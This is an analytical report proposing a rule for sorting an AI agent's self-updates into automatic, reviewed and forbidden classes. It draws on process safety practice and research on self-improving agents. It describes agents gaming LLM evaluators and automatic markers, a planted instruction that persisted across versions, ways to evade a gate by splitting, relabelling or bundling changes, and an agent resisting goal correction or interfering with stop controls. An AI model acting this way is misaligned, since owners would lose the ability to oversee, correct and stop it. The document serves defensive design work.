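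Independent reviewers also need to know the work. OSHA recommends that at least one team member be familiar with the process, and that the team understand how people actually do the job. In their guidance on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call for end users, safety experts and specialists in the type of machine learning involved. For the 30-day rule, each reviewer could catch a problem the others might miss: a buyer would know about the August closure, someone who handles product safety would know about the heater, and a developer would know how the script reads dates.

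A small company may not have three such people, but it can at least decide in advance whom to call about each type of change. Otherwise it depends on the reviewer recognising a gap in their own knowledge, which the managers at Flixborough didn't do.

### When the reviewer is a language model

A second model can review a change at any hour for very little money. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes using one for several months to approve changes to other models' instructions, mostly instructions for reviewing contracts. Wahi argues that a model's approval should be treated as advice that fixed checks can overrule.

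In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses failures and another drafts a change, but neither can apply it. Ordinary code first checks that the change is small, keeps the required output format and doesn't tell the model to read files or run commands. A reviewing model then judges whether the change is likely to help in general. If it approves, the system applies the change and repeats the tests. In symbols, let $S$ be the current instructions and $p$ the change. Let $M(p)$ be 1 if the change passes the fixed checks, $T(p)$ be 1 if the reviewer approves it, and $R$ be the share of test cases passed. The system keeps the change only if

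$$M(p) = 1, \quad T(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(S \text{ with } p) \ge R(S).$$

The reviewer can't rescue a change that fails a fixed check.

Wahi counts 13 times in about 50 rounds when the fixed checks and tests rejected or reversed a change. In six of these, the reviewing model had approved a change that then made performance worse, once reducing the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi doesn't say how many changes the reviewer approved in total, so we can't calculate the reviewer's error rate. The count of 13 is also slightly unreliable. It includes a change that replaced scoring instructions with a placeholder, but Wahi says elsewhere that the automated gate accepted that change and only a person noticed.

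Every model in the system came from the same family, so the reviewer may have missed these problems because it shared the proposer's assumptions. But Wahi didn't test a reviewer from another family, and offers a simpler explanation: nobody can tell how a change will perform by reading it. If that is right, a human reader would have missed some of the six too. Both explanations are reasons to test changes as well as read them, but only the first is a reason to expect a reviewer from another family to do better.

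The evidence is clearer that a system can learn to get a model reviewer's approval without doing better work. One of Wahi's optimisers found that an evaluator was more likely to accept explanations containing certain keywords, and added them to every explanation. The evaluator's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faulty clauses. Retries carry the same risk because each rejection gives the proposer more information about what the reviewer will accept. This is another reason why Hope's high block rate is not very reassuring.

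Fixed checks also miss some hazards. For example, Wahi's scan for forbidden instructions recognises only known phrasings. The 30-day rule is short and correctly formatted, so it would probably pass every check of this kind, and the repeated tests would show lower costs. A fixed check should therefore be able to reject a change, but passing it should not be enough for approval where a mistake could hurt somebody. For a change like this one, a model could help by listing every hidden note and suggesting deviations, but a person who knows about recalls should make the decision.

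### Delay, rubber-stamping and bypass

Reviewers may not keep this up. AllPath's six proposals waited a median of 8.8 hours for one interested operator. With dozens a day, the reviewer may start approving everything, or the owner may switch review off. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) describes a "check the box" mentality in plants, even though investigations show that reviews miss hazards. Fatigue and carelessness contribute, but Siddique cites research that traces over-reliance on automated systems to how human attention works, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve the problem.

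Process safety practitioners usually match the depth of a review to the risk. NOPSEMA (2022), Australia's offshore safety regulator, tells operators to choose a technique that gives adequate depth. If the warehouse agent proposes 40 changes a day, a ten-minute review of each would take about 67 hours over ten working days. The owner might divide these 400 proposals as follows.

| Review | Proposals | Time for each | Total staff time |
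|---|---|---|---|
| Machine checks alone | 300 | None | None |
| Checklist | 80 | One person, 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| What-if | 19 | Two people, 15 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| HAZOP | 1 | Three people, 2 hours | 6 hours |

The total is 19.5 hours, less than a third of the original figure, and the riskiest change gets far more attention than before. These proportions are invented, and machine checks would probably settle fewer than 300 proposals while most of what the agent writes is free text. If they settled only 100 and the other 200 needed a checklist, the total would rise to 29.5 hours. The HAZOP should not run much longer than two hours at a stretch, because Haugen and Rausand set that as the limit, and Pasman and Rogers warn that people who spend a morning on this work get much less done in the afternoon.

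If proposals still arrive faster than people can review them, the queue will grow. If 12 arrive each day and reviewers have time for only 10, 40 will be waiting after 20 working days. The owner can limit how many the agent submits, which would also encourage it to drop weak ideas. A proposal that waits too long should lapse, since automatic approval after a deadline would reward the agent for overloading the reviewer. Waiting can also do harm when a proposal repairs a dangerous fault. When a plant has several analyses to do, OSHA advises starting with those where an accident could affect the most people, and a reviewer could order the queue in a similar way.

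Plants also track overdue work. When an audit finds a problem, OSHA recommends recording who is responsible for correcting it, reporting on progress, and documenting the reason if nobody takes action. An agent's owner could keep Mundy's counts of overdue temporary changes and unfinished tasks, and also count proposals past their deadline. If the heater is still missing from the block list three weeks after the HAZOP, a weekly count of unfinished tasks will include it.

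None of these figures would reveal a reviewer who approves everything on time. Wahi plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. An owner could similarly add a few deliberately harmful proposals to the queue each month, marked so that the gate would never apply them. With five a month, a reviewer who approves everything unread would miss them all in the first month, while one who normally catches four in five would miss all five only about once in 3,000 months.

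Bypass is harder to measure. The gate can stop an agent from saving a change without approval, but the agent might put the same rule into each day's work plan, where it never persists and so never counts as a self-update. People can also avoid review by moving a type of change into the automatic class because the queue is long. The owner should record every such move with its reason and have someone outside the purchasing team approve it. If requests for exceptions keep increasing, the review process is probably too slow, and the owner should shorten the checklist or find another reviewer before people give up on review.

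## Which changes should an agent never apply itself?

A gate can test a new ranking rule because the rule and the test are separate. Suppose the warehouse agent instead proposes a change to the test, leaving December out of the orders that the gate replays because Christmas sales are unusual. Replaying orders can't reveal the flaw in this change, since it doesn't alter any order. The harm comes months later, when a formula that holds too little stock for December passes the weakened test.

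If the new gate evaluates itself, its approval means nothing, because a gate that accepted everything would also accept itself. If the old gate evaluates the new one, it compares the orders and finds no difference. Lonkar's gate would reject the change on its own for lack of a gain, but the agent could get it approved by bundling it with a real improvement. A fixed check that no other file has changed would block the bundle, but only because that check already prevents the agent from changing the gate.

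A fault in the gate also does more damage than a fault in one rule. Suppose the agent makes ten harmful proposals a month and the gate wrongly accepts 2% of them, which is two or three a year. If an edit to the gate raises that share to 30%, it will accept 36 a year. The owner would see fewer rejections and might conclude that the agent had improved. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) draws the same distinction between an unsafe skill, which affects later tasks, and a change to the procedure for admitting skills, which can affect many later updates.

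An owner could test a new gate on a library of old proposals already known to be harmful or harmless. This is a good test, but an agent that could edit the library could get any gate approved. A second test to protect the library would need protection too, so there must be some component that the agent can't write to. Gong and colleagues conclude that approval of a change to an evaluator or update procedure must stay with an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.

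Restoring a good test may not undo the harmful changes that a bad one allowed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters planted practice tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would normally reject. The first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further practice on clean ones. This was a deliberate attack on the tests, but an agent that weakened its own tests by mistake could cause similar lasting problems.

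### What belongs in the protected set?

The *protected set* is the set of components the agent cannot write to. It has to include the gate, whatever the owner would need in order to discover that the gate had failed, and whatever limits the damage until then.

| Component | A change the warehouse agent might want | Why the agent may not apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending limits | Raise the $5,000 ceiling, because bulk orders are cheaper | They cap the damage from anything the gate misses |
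| Approval rules | Count "looks fine" in a buyer's email as approval | The agent could choose whose agreement counts |
| Monitoring and logs | Stop recording rejected suppliers, to save space | The owner could no longer find out what went wrong |
| Stop and rollback controls | Finish the current batch of orders before stopping | The owner needs them most when the agent is malfunctioning |
| Tests and evaluators | Leave December out of the replay | Later changes would face an easier test |
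| Stated objective | Shorten "keep the shelves stocked at reasonable cost" to "keep costs down" | Every score depends on it, so failure could look like success |
| Sorting rule | Make all changes to the ranking rule automatic | The agent could use it to release any other component from protection |

Ouroboros and AllPath already withhold some of these from their agents, including spending limits in the first and trade authorisation in the second.

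Blocking the agent from editing a file is not always enough. Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark in which false memories of having permission led agents to take unauthorised actions. The gate should look up approvals in a record that the agent can't write to, not in the agent's notes. The data behind a test needs the same protection. If the agent enters the delivery dates that an evaluator uses to calculate lateness, it can change its score without touching the evaluator. Dates from the scanner at the loading dock would be safer.

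Logs are hard to protect from changes because the agent's activity has to add to them. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the gate records each decision before any change takes effect. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. All 540 logs from the experiments, 43,814 records in total, passed a check for such breaks. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate every fingerprint, so the owner should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

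### How plants handle safety interlocks

Chemical plants have a similar list of things that the everyday controls may not change. The international standard IEC 61511 covers *safety instrumented systems*, the sensors, controllers and valves that act when a process becomes dangerous, such as an interlock that cuts the feed to an overheating reactor. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition, which IEC replaced in 2016.

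The agent's closest counterpart is the plant's ordinary control system, which keeps the temperature steady from day to day. Unless that system meets the safety standard itself, the 2003 text requires it to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. Operators must not be able to change the safety software from their screens. The plant must normally also have a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety controller. For one grade of safety function, a plant may use a general-purpose controller based on its past record, but only if the controller uses neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration".

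Plants do bypass interlocks, for instance to let a technician test a sensor without shutting down the reactor. Under the 2003 text, a key lock or password must protect the bypass switch, an alarm or procedure must alert the operator, and the bypass should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. Schneider Electric quotes later wording that permits continued operation only if a hazards analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, quotes the standard's definition of these measures as temporary, planned and documented ways to manage the risk. For example, a colleague might watch a second thermometer beside the stop button for at most an hour while the technician works on the temperature sensor.

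Owners should therefore still be able to make changes that are forbidden to the agent. Suppose the warehouse needs $12,000 worth of heaters before a cold spell. The finance manager could raise the $5,000 ceiling for that one order until five o'clock, and a buyer could check the order before it goes out. Logging and the stop control would keep working, and the payment system would restore the ceiling automatically.

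The agent could ask for this exception, but its request must not activate it. The 2003 text warns of the same problem in plants. If operators select a bypass in the ordinary control system, which passes it to the safety system, a fault in the control system can stop the safety system from acting, so the control system becomes safety-related too. Similarly, if the payment system accepted the agent's message that finance had approved an order, the ceiling would be only as reliable as the agent.

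### Could a proof replace the protected set?

The theoretical Gödel machine, which gave Wu and colleagues' gate its name, has no protected software at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, lets it rewrite even the code that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching}),$$

where $u$ is usually the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. It may even replace its goal, provided that the new goal is provably better by the standards of the old one. Only parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock, are out of reach.

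In theory this avoids self-certification, because the old code evaluates the switch and the comparison covers everything that follows from it, including any later rewrites by the new code. If leaving December out of the tests would let a bad formula through next winter, the comparison would count that loss against the change today.

But a proof needs premises. Schmidhuber's machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, goal and environment. For the warehouse agent, somebody would need axioms about how suppliers and customers behave, and about how a language model will respond to a note it has never seen. Nobody can describe the model's response in useful detail. Schmidhuber replies that axioms can include probabilities, so the environment needn't be certain. But the axioms still have to allow for what might happen, and if they leave out supplier fraud, a valid proof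 can support a change that invites it. A more powerful theorem prover wouldn't help, because it can't check whether its premises are true.

Even with true premises, some improvements have no proof, and others have proofs that would take too long to find. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore both kinds. A proof also shows only that a change serves the stated goal. If that goal includes cost and punctuality but not fire safety, the machine could correctly prove that it should resume buying the recalled heater.

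Proofs are more practical for narrow changes. When someone rewrites a short script to run faster, a program can sometimes prove that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input. An agent might likewise prove that a faster gate accepts exactly the same proposals as the current one. The owner could then approve the faster gate with little further testing, as long as the agent did not control the program that checked the proof.

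### Would an agent want to change its own goal?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue that removing the motive for harmful changes should be more robust than blocking them in highly intelligent agents, since it would be hard to keep such agents from finding ways to modify themselves. They analyse three idealised agents that each maximise a sum of future scores, with later scores counting for less.

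Suppose the warehouse agent scores between 0 and 1 each day for how well it stocks the shelves, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. A steady daily score of $r$ is then worth

$$r + 0.9r + 0.9^2r + \dots = 10r.$$

Ordinary work scores 0.8 a day, which is worth 8. The agent could instead give itself a new goal that awards full marks whatever happens. It would then have no reason to order anything, and the state of the shelves would score only 0.1 a day under the old goal.

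| Agent | How it values the new goal | Change | No change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new goal | 10 | 8 | It changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By the old goal, assuming that it will act as before | 8 | 8 | It is indifferent, so it may change by accident |
| Realistic | By the old goal, predicting how it will really act | 1 | 8 | It keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every modified version of it will also act optimally by that goal. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it doesn't rule out tampering with the information used to compute the agent's score. In their example, a chess-playing agent leaves its goal alone but might still alter the chess program to report wins.

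A language model doesn't calculate sums like these, so the theorems don't predict what a deployed agent will do. The ignorant agent is probably the closest match to an honest mistake. An agent that deletes a dull paragraph from its instructions may not consider how the deletion will affect its behavior next month.

If the owners of a realistic agent wrote its goal badly and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction is a loss under its present goal. An agent that reliably preserves its goal may therefore have more reason than the others to interfere with a stop control. Good motives would be valuable in an agent, but owners would still need the protected set, particularly while they can't reliably check an agent's motives.

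### The dispute over weights

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should be able to train its own model. Akhtyamov rules it out for credit decisions. An edit to the harness is a named change with a cause, a test and an earlier version to restore, but a change to the weights can't be broken down into named edits for a supervisor to review. Gong and colleagues add that training can alter behaviour well beyond the training tasks, and that in one study a hidden harmful behaviour survived later safety training.

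Others also change the model's weights. According to Akhtyamov, HarnessX can change them together with its harness, and Pu and colleagues cite further systems that make lasting changes to their own models. The main reason is that some abilities are hard to write down. Akhtyamov concedes that an agent that can change only its harness can't learn anything that instructions and combinations of existing tools can't express.

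Readability alone doesn't settle the dispute. Wahi's reviewing model could read every change to a set of instructions but still approved several that made performance worse. Under the FDA's change control plans, a company can control retraining by testing the whole retrained model before release, without reading any weights.

A better reason for caution is that a weight change can affect behavior beyond what the training targeted. For example, self-training almost ended the small coding model's refusals to write malicious programs. In some systems, the model also scores its own candidate updates, so training it changes the evaluator too and makes self-certification a direct problem.

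For most owners, changes an agent makes to its own weights belong in the forbidden class for now. The agent could still collect examples and propose a training run, but the owner would carry it out and test the resulting model as a new release. The case for an exception would be strongest for a narrow task with thorough tests and a separate evaluator.

### What if the safeguard is wrong?

Safeguards have faults too, and the agent may be the first to encounter them, as when Akhtyamov's overly strict limit on losses blocked a correct repair. If the protected set is fixed, the agent cannot change such a limit, so a bad safeguard could stay in place longer than necessary.

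However, an agent can't easily tell an overly strict gate from a bad proposal, since both end in rejection. Doubling Akhtyamov's limit to 1% let the correct repair through, but a limit of 13% would also have let through the harmful proposal to stop flagging formal listings. An agent that could raise the limit until its proposal passed might have gone past 1%.

The agent may still propose the repair and submit the case that exposed the fault, a corrected version of the safeguard and a list of past decisions that would have come out differently. The owner can then score the same saved version of the agent with the old test and the new one, as Gong and colleagues recommend for detecting changes in an evaluator. If the agent scores 82% on the old test and 91% on the new one, the extra nine points come from the test, not from any progress. The new test may still be more accurate.

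The fault remains while a proposal is under review. When plant staff find a dangerous fault in a safety system that has no backup and acts only in an emergency, the 2003 text gives them two options. They can bring the process to a safe state, or repair the fault within a planned time while temporary measures reduce the risk at least as much as the working system did. If the repair overruns, they must bring the process to a safe state.

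If the gate is faulty, the safe state is usually to reject every self-update while the agent keeps running its current version. This delays improvements but adds no danger. If the fault is in the spending check or the stop control, the agent should stop placing orders until someone has repaired the fault. If the current version is itself dangerous, as in the permissions experiment, the owner has to restore a tested earlier version or pause the agent.

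Even letting the agent tighten its own safeguards may be unsafe, because it isn't always obvious which change is stricter. A monitor that reports every order, not just unusual ones, might bury the one report that matters. It would be simpler to let the agent stop itself at any time and leave the restart to a person. Similarly, when a safety instrumented system shuts a process down, the process normally stays down until a reset.

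## How would a rule sort self-updates into the three classes?

The rule below is a new proposal based on plant practice and the experiments on agents. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on a working agent. The gate must resolve six questions about a self-update before the update can take effect.

1. Does it change anything in the protected set? If so, it is forbidden, because a weakened test or limit would let later harmful changes through.
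2. Does it widen what the agent can reach, spend or delegate, or change its model? If so, it needs review at least, because later mistakes could then do more damage. A coding agent that installs a software package, for example, can afterwards do anything the package can, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out.
3. Does it take a component outside its written envelope? If so, or if the component has no envelope, it needs review, like a brass valve where the specification calls for steel.
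4. Could it lead to actions that nobody can undo? If so, it needs review, because restoring the old version of the agent doesn't reverse them, as Lonkar notes.
5. Would the existing tests and monitoring miss an error in it? If so, it needs review. The bypass at Flixborough passed its leak tests, and CrowdStrike's file passed its validator.
6. Has the agent used up its allowance of automatic changes since the last full review, or does this change interact with one of them? If so, it needs review, because Tayebati and colleagues saw an agent lose its early lead as rules that had each passed the gate piled up.

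If all six answers are no, the change is automatic. If any answer is unclear, the change goes to a reviewer. Writing $q_1$ to $q_6$ for the answers,

$$\text{class} = \begin{cases} \text{forbidden} & \text{if } q_1 = \text{yes} \\ \text{automatic} & \text{if } q_1 = q_2 = \dots = q_6 = \text{no} \\ \text{reviewed} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An automatic change must still pass its machine checks, such as a replay of past orders. The harness then logs it, and someone later examines a sample of these changes. If 2% of automatic changes were harmful, a random sample of 30 would have a $1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$ chance of including at least one harmful change, and a sample of 100 would have about an 87% chance. Finding one would be a reason to narrow the envelope that allowed it.

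The second question covers switching to a model that someone else trained. For most owners, the agent still may not train its own weights.

### How the gate gets its answers

The owner can record the answers in advance in a table with one row for each component. The gate can then look up the answers, which the agent shouldn't supply itself. The row for the warehouse agent's spare-stock setting might show that the setting isn't protected, gives the agent no new powers and has an envelope of 5 to 20 days. The table is part of the sorting rule, so it belongs in the protected set.

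Two of the questions take more work to answer. One is whether the tests would miss an error, which the owner can check by planting one. If the replay of last December still passes with the spare stock set to zero, the tests would miss a shortage, and changes to the spare-stock setting need review until someone improves the tests.

The question about undoing needs a threshold because no action can be undone completely. For example, a customer who finds an empty shelf may never come back. The warehouse owner might answer yes for any unrecoverable loss above $1,000, any danger to a person and any leak of private information. The owner accepts the risk of smaller losses when writing the envelope.

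The evidence doesn't settle how many automatic changes to allow. The warehouse owner might start with 100 in all and three to any one component, then adjust these numbers based on what the full reviews find.

### Ten updates from the warehouse agent

| Proposed update | Deciding answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one digit of a phone number that staff use to ask where a lorry is | All six are no | Automatic |
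| Cut spare stock from 12 days to 9 | All six are no | Automatic |
| Correct the phone number that finance calls to confirm a supplier's bank details | A payment to a thief may be unrecoverable | Reviewed |
| Add a note that a supplier needs no order confirmation | Free text has no envelope | Reviewed |
| Skip a stock check that keeps failing at weekends | Without the check, errors in the stock records would go unnoticed | Reviewed |
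| Make each order cover 21 days of demand instead of 14 | It interacts with the recent cut in spare stock | Reviewed |
| Save a script that joins two permitted tools | Unclear whether it widens the agent's reach | Reviewed |
| Switch to a newer language model | It changes the model | Reviewed |
| Raise the order limit from $5,000 to $8,000 | The limit is in the protected set | Forbidden |
| Leave December out of the replayed orders | The test is in the protected set | Forbidden |

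Only two of the ten are automatic, but this doesn't show what share of real updates would be automatic. An agent might correct a hundred phone numbers for every new model it proposes.

The two phone numbers fall into different classes because people use them differently, so the owner's table needs a separate row for each use.

The note about order confirmations is short and may well be true, but the reviewer should ask where it came from. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) traces unsupported statements about approval in summaries that agents write for their own later use. In 46 of 64 cases in its development data, the statement began as the agent's own earlier guess, and the agent had originally hedged 28 of those guesses. In the held-out data, 85 of 110 cases followed a rejected or denied tool call. Such a statement can also come from a remark by someone with no authority to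 approve anything, such as a comment that changes to scheduled jobs don't need approval. The warehouse agent's note could have started this way if a supplier's salesman wrote "no need to confirm" in an email. The buyers introduced confirmations to catch lost orders, and the salesman can't waive them.

Suppose the stock check, which compares the records with the shelf scanners, fails every weekend because the scanners restart on Saturday mornings. Skipping the check on weekends would stop the error messages, but if Friday's records were wrong, the agent would order from them until Monday. The owner had treated the check's timetable as an ordinary setting, so the change falls in the reviewed class. If the check could also block an order, it would belong in the protected set, and only the owner could suspend it. In either case, a reviewer would do better to get the scanners fixed, or to have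 someone count the fastest-selling items on Saturday in the meantime.

The larger order size is within its own envelope, and $21 + 9 = 30$ days of stock fits in the warehouse. But when the gate tested the cut to 9 days of reserve, it replayed orders that arrived every two weeks. Nobody has tested the smaller reserve with orders every three weeks, when each forecast has to cover a longer period.

The script joins a tool that reads suppliers' price lists to a tool that sends emails. The agent could already use one tool after the other, so arguably its reach hasn't grown. But until now the model composed each email separately, whereas the script would send whatever it found in the price file and might send one supplier's prices to another. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is new reach, so the change goes to a reviewer, who might approve the script on condition that it can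 only email the warehouse's own staff.

A newer model might improve every score and still respond differently to notes that the old model had handled safely. The switch would change only one line in the agent's files, the one with the model's name. The reviewer therefore needs results from the whole agent, including how often it refuses requests it should refuse.

### Why the gate must read the change itself

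Suppose the agent describes an update as "tidy up duplicate supplier notes", but the update also deletes the note about the recalled heater. The agent may have honestly mistaken the recall note for a duplicate. If the gate relied on the description, it would be classifying what the agent meant to do rather than what the update does.

The mistake can also occur between the proposal and the running agent. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that had to roll back one version of an agent because the intended change was never properly applied to its prompt. Testing the intended wording would not have shown whether the running agent used it. The gate should therefore compare the stored files before and after the change, then check that the agent has loaded the same text that passed.

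*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests a way to detect changes that nobody submitted. A program would calculate fingerprints of the agent's instructions, model name, tools and memory, and tie the agent's credentials to them. If any of these changed, the credentials would stop working until someone authorised the agent again. On its own, this would be impractical for an agent that saves notes every day, because each note would lock it out. With the sorting rule, the gate could renew the credentials as soon as a change passed the automatic route, and leave them blocked if a change had bypassed the gate. A fingerprint shows only that something changed, so the gate still has to compare the files to find out what.

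The comparison also has to include everything the change installs. A new package may take one line in the agent's files but add thousands of lines of code that someone else wrote and can update. The gate should list everything the package installs, pin the version, and treat a later version as another change.

Some products avoid the problem of descriptions by sorting changes by where the agent writes them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a service for running scientific workflows in which coding agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. By default, a write anywhere else in the user's home folder needs confirmation, because it might alter the agent's own permissions. This is a robust first check because an agent can't easily disguise a file's location, but it is coarse. In the warehouse, the buyers' standing instructions are in the same folder as the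 supplier notes, so a rule based on folders would treat changes to both the same way.

### Splitting, relabelling and bundling

An agent could make a large change without review by splitting it into small steps. Suppose the owner had allowed any cut in spare stock of up to 25%. Ten 25% cuts would each pass, but together they would reduce 12 days of stock to $12 \times 0.75^{10} \approx 0.7$ days. An envelope with fixed limits prevents this, since the agent can't go below 5 days however many steps it takes.

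A change that the agent splits between components is harder to catch. For example, one setting might exempt a category of supplier from order confirmations, while a separate field records each supplier's category. The agent first sets the exemption to "preferred", a category that contains no suppliers, so a replay of past orders shows no effect. A week later it moves a supplier into that category. Both values are within their envelopes, but that supplier's orders no longer need confirmation. The gate can detect this if it records which fields each script reads, because the exemption script reads both fields. It should also classify the total difference since the last full review, excluding anything a reviewer has approved, because splitting a change doesn't alter the total.

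An agent could get around a gate that relies on labels by mislabelling its changes. It might call a permanent change temporary, or describe a new policy as a bug fix. It might also write an instruction into a field meant for data, so that a supplier's name becomes "Northern Boxes (always order first)". If the model reads that field, the words can affect its decisions just as an instruction would. The classification should therefore depend on which program or model will read the text, and an envelope for a name should allow only names from the company register.

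Bundling can hide a questionable change inside a useful one. The AllPath revision that repaired the faulty 12% limit also deleted one of the strategy's buying rules, with a separate justification, and the operator approved both. *HarnessX* adopted an edit that changed a tool, a prompt and some settings together, and the agent's score on research questions rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the newly solved questions reflected better searching, but some passed because the agent exploited patterns in the format that the automatic marker accepted. The system detected this a round later from records of how the agent had worked, since the score alone couldn't show it. A bundle should take the strictest class of any of its parts, and a reviewer should be able to send it back for the agent to separate.

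An agent can evade the rule in these ways without intending to deceive, because trying many versions of a change and keeping whichever one passes tends to expose the rule's gaps. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a system for managing computer clusters that stops the agent and hands the problem to a person after repeated refusals under its policies, or repeated failed attempts to repair the same thing. The warehouse gate could do the same after, say, three rejected proposals for one component.

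### Applying the rule to four past cases

The rule would have required a review in each of these cases, but a review would not necessarily have prevented the damage.

| Case | Reason for review | What the review would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flixborough's bypass pipe | No specification covered a pipe with two bends | A mechanical engineer |
| CrowdStrike's content file | A crashed computer may be unable to download the correction | A trial on real computers |
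| HarnessX's six reminders | Each was free text | A test of all the reminders together |
| AllPath's 56 automatic revisions | Each rewrote free text that the agent reads | Time, and a sound view of the market |

Sending the bypass plan back to the managers who had already agreed on it would have changed little at Flixborough. The rule would also have missed the earlier water spray unless someone had submitted it as a change. A gate that compares an agent's files would catch an edit that nobody submitted, but not a change in the agent's surroundings, such as a supplier that stops discarding duplicate orders without notice.

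CrowdStrike's file appeared to fit its envelope, so asking about the envelope would not have kept it from being released. Asking about undoing and tests would have, if somebody had answered honestly before the crash. A person reading the file would probably not have noticed the missing 21st value, and reading every file would delay protection against new attacks. It would have been better to add trials on real computers and a staged release, which would have changed the answers to the questions about undoing and tests. The company could then reasonably have made most content files automatic.

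The six reminders in HarnessX would have gone to a reviewer one at a time. The reviewing model approved the harmful sixth, despite having flagged the pattern, because earlier predictions about which tasks each edit would fix had mostly come true (23 of 24 for the first edit, for example) and the records showed no losses. A person with the same records might have approved it too. If the owner had instead written an envelope that made short reminders automatic, with an allowance of three per component, the fourth would have triggered a review at about the time the agent's success rate peaked at 100%.

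AllPath is the best test of the workload. All 56 revisions would have needed review because each rewrote the thesis, the written reason for holding the shares, which the agent reads in later sessions. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have taken 9 hours and 20 minutes over five weeks, or a little under two hours a week. One interested operator could manage this, although the revisions would again have waited hours to take effect instead of two minutes.

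The owner could have fewer revisions to review by keeping the thesis out of the agent's later sessions and giving each numerical condition its own range. Zhang and Li report that 16 of the revisions added trading rules and 6 removed some. Between 16 and 22 revisions, depending on how many did both, would still need review because they added or removed rules, leaving at most 40 that might be automatic. Some evidence supports reviewing these revisions but not edits to conditions. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added, but never restored the old value of any of the 67 conditions it had edited. This evidence is weak, because prices had moved and the old values may have been useless by then.

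Real money would complicate this division. Some of AllPath's rules can trade without the operator's approval, and a completed trade can't be undone. Changing a number in one of those rules would need review unless the system's limits on the size and number of trades kept the worst loss below the owner's threshold. The question about undoing would rarely have applied to the 24 revisions on the account that can't trade.

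The review workload grows quickly when agents write rules for themselves as fast as they do in a benchmark run. In the experiment by Tayebati and colleagues, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, all of them free text. At three minutes each, reading them all would take about 115 hours. If machine checks came first and people read only the 1,244 rules that the gate kept, it would take about 62 hours. That would save about 53 hours but still leave too much work for one part-time reviewer.

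All four cases were known when the rule was written, and several of them shaped it. The fact that the rule sends them to review is therefore no better evidence for it than an agent's success on the orders it used to develop a change is for that change. The allowance of three is a particularly clear example, since a limit of six would have let all of HarnessX's reminders through. Three of the four cases are also known mainly for their failures, so they are of little use for estimating how many harmless changes the rule would delay.

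### Other ways of sorting, proposed in 2026

Lonkar's scheme is the closest, because it also sorts proposed changes to an agent. It has three levels of risk, with examples of each, but leaves the exact definitions to the organisation. A change of wording is low-risk, a change to how the agent searches its memory is medium, and a change to financial workflows or access to sensitive data is high. The level determines how widely and for how long the trial runs, who must approve the change and who can reverse it.

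Lonkar's levels and the six questions differ mainly on changes to wording. Lonkar's low level could include many edits that would go to a reviewer under the six questions. That may be right for a report heading, but HarnessX's reminders were also only words, as were the expert-written skills that got worse when models rewrote them. It seems safer to start by reviewing edits to any text that the model reads as guidance, then exempt particular kinds of text once there is evidence that editing them does no harm. Lonkar's requirement that the owner assign the level before seeing the test results is also worth copying, because an excellent score might tempt the owner to classify a change as low-risk.

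Hakim, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ANNEAL*, use a score instead of questions. Their system repairs an agent's written procedures after a failure, and it either applies a repair automatically, holds it for a person or vetoes it. It estimates the probability $q$ that the repair breaks a rule about values, such as a ban on some action, and the share $b$ of the agent's procedures that it affects. The risk is then

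$$s = 0.8q + 0.2b,$$

and a person must approve the repair if $s$ exceeds 0.6 or if a separate overall score is too low. A repair with a 70% chance of breaking a rule that affects a tenth of the procedures would have $s = 0.58$, so it would not need a person's approval on grounds of risk. A separate veto might still block it, and Hakim and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.3 where safety is critical. The example still shows the weakness of a weighted score. A small reach can partly compensate for a high chance of harm, whereas under the six questions a single yes is enough.

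Their experiment also shows that holding a repair for review can make tasks fail. In six online-shopping tasks, the ordering tool had started to require a new kind of login token. The agent proposed the correct repair each time, but the system held it for a person, and all six tasks failed. Without these controls, the agent repaired the tool on the first task and completed all six. Under the six questions, a change to how a tool logs in would also go to a reviewer. The number of failed tasks would depend mostly on how soon somebody answered, since one approval after the first failure would probably have saved the other five. Hakim and colleagues also tested the controls on eight invented repairs and report that every decision was correct. But their main text counts three automatic repairs and three held for a person, while their appendix counts four and two.

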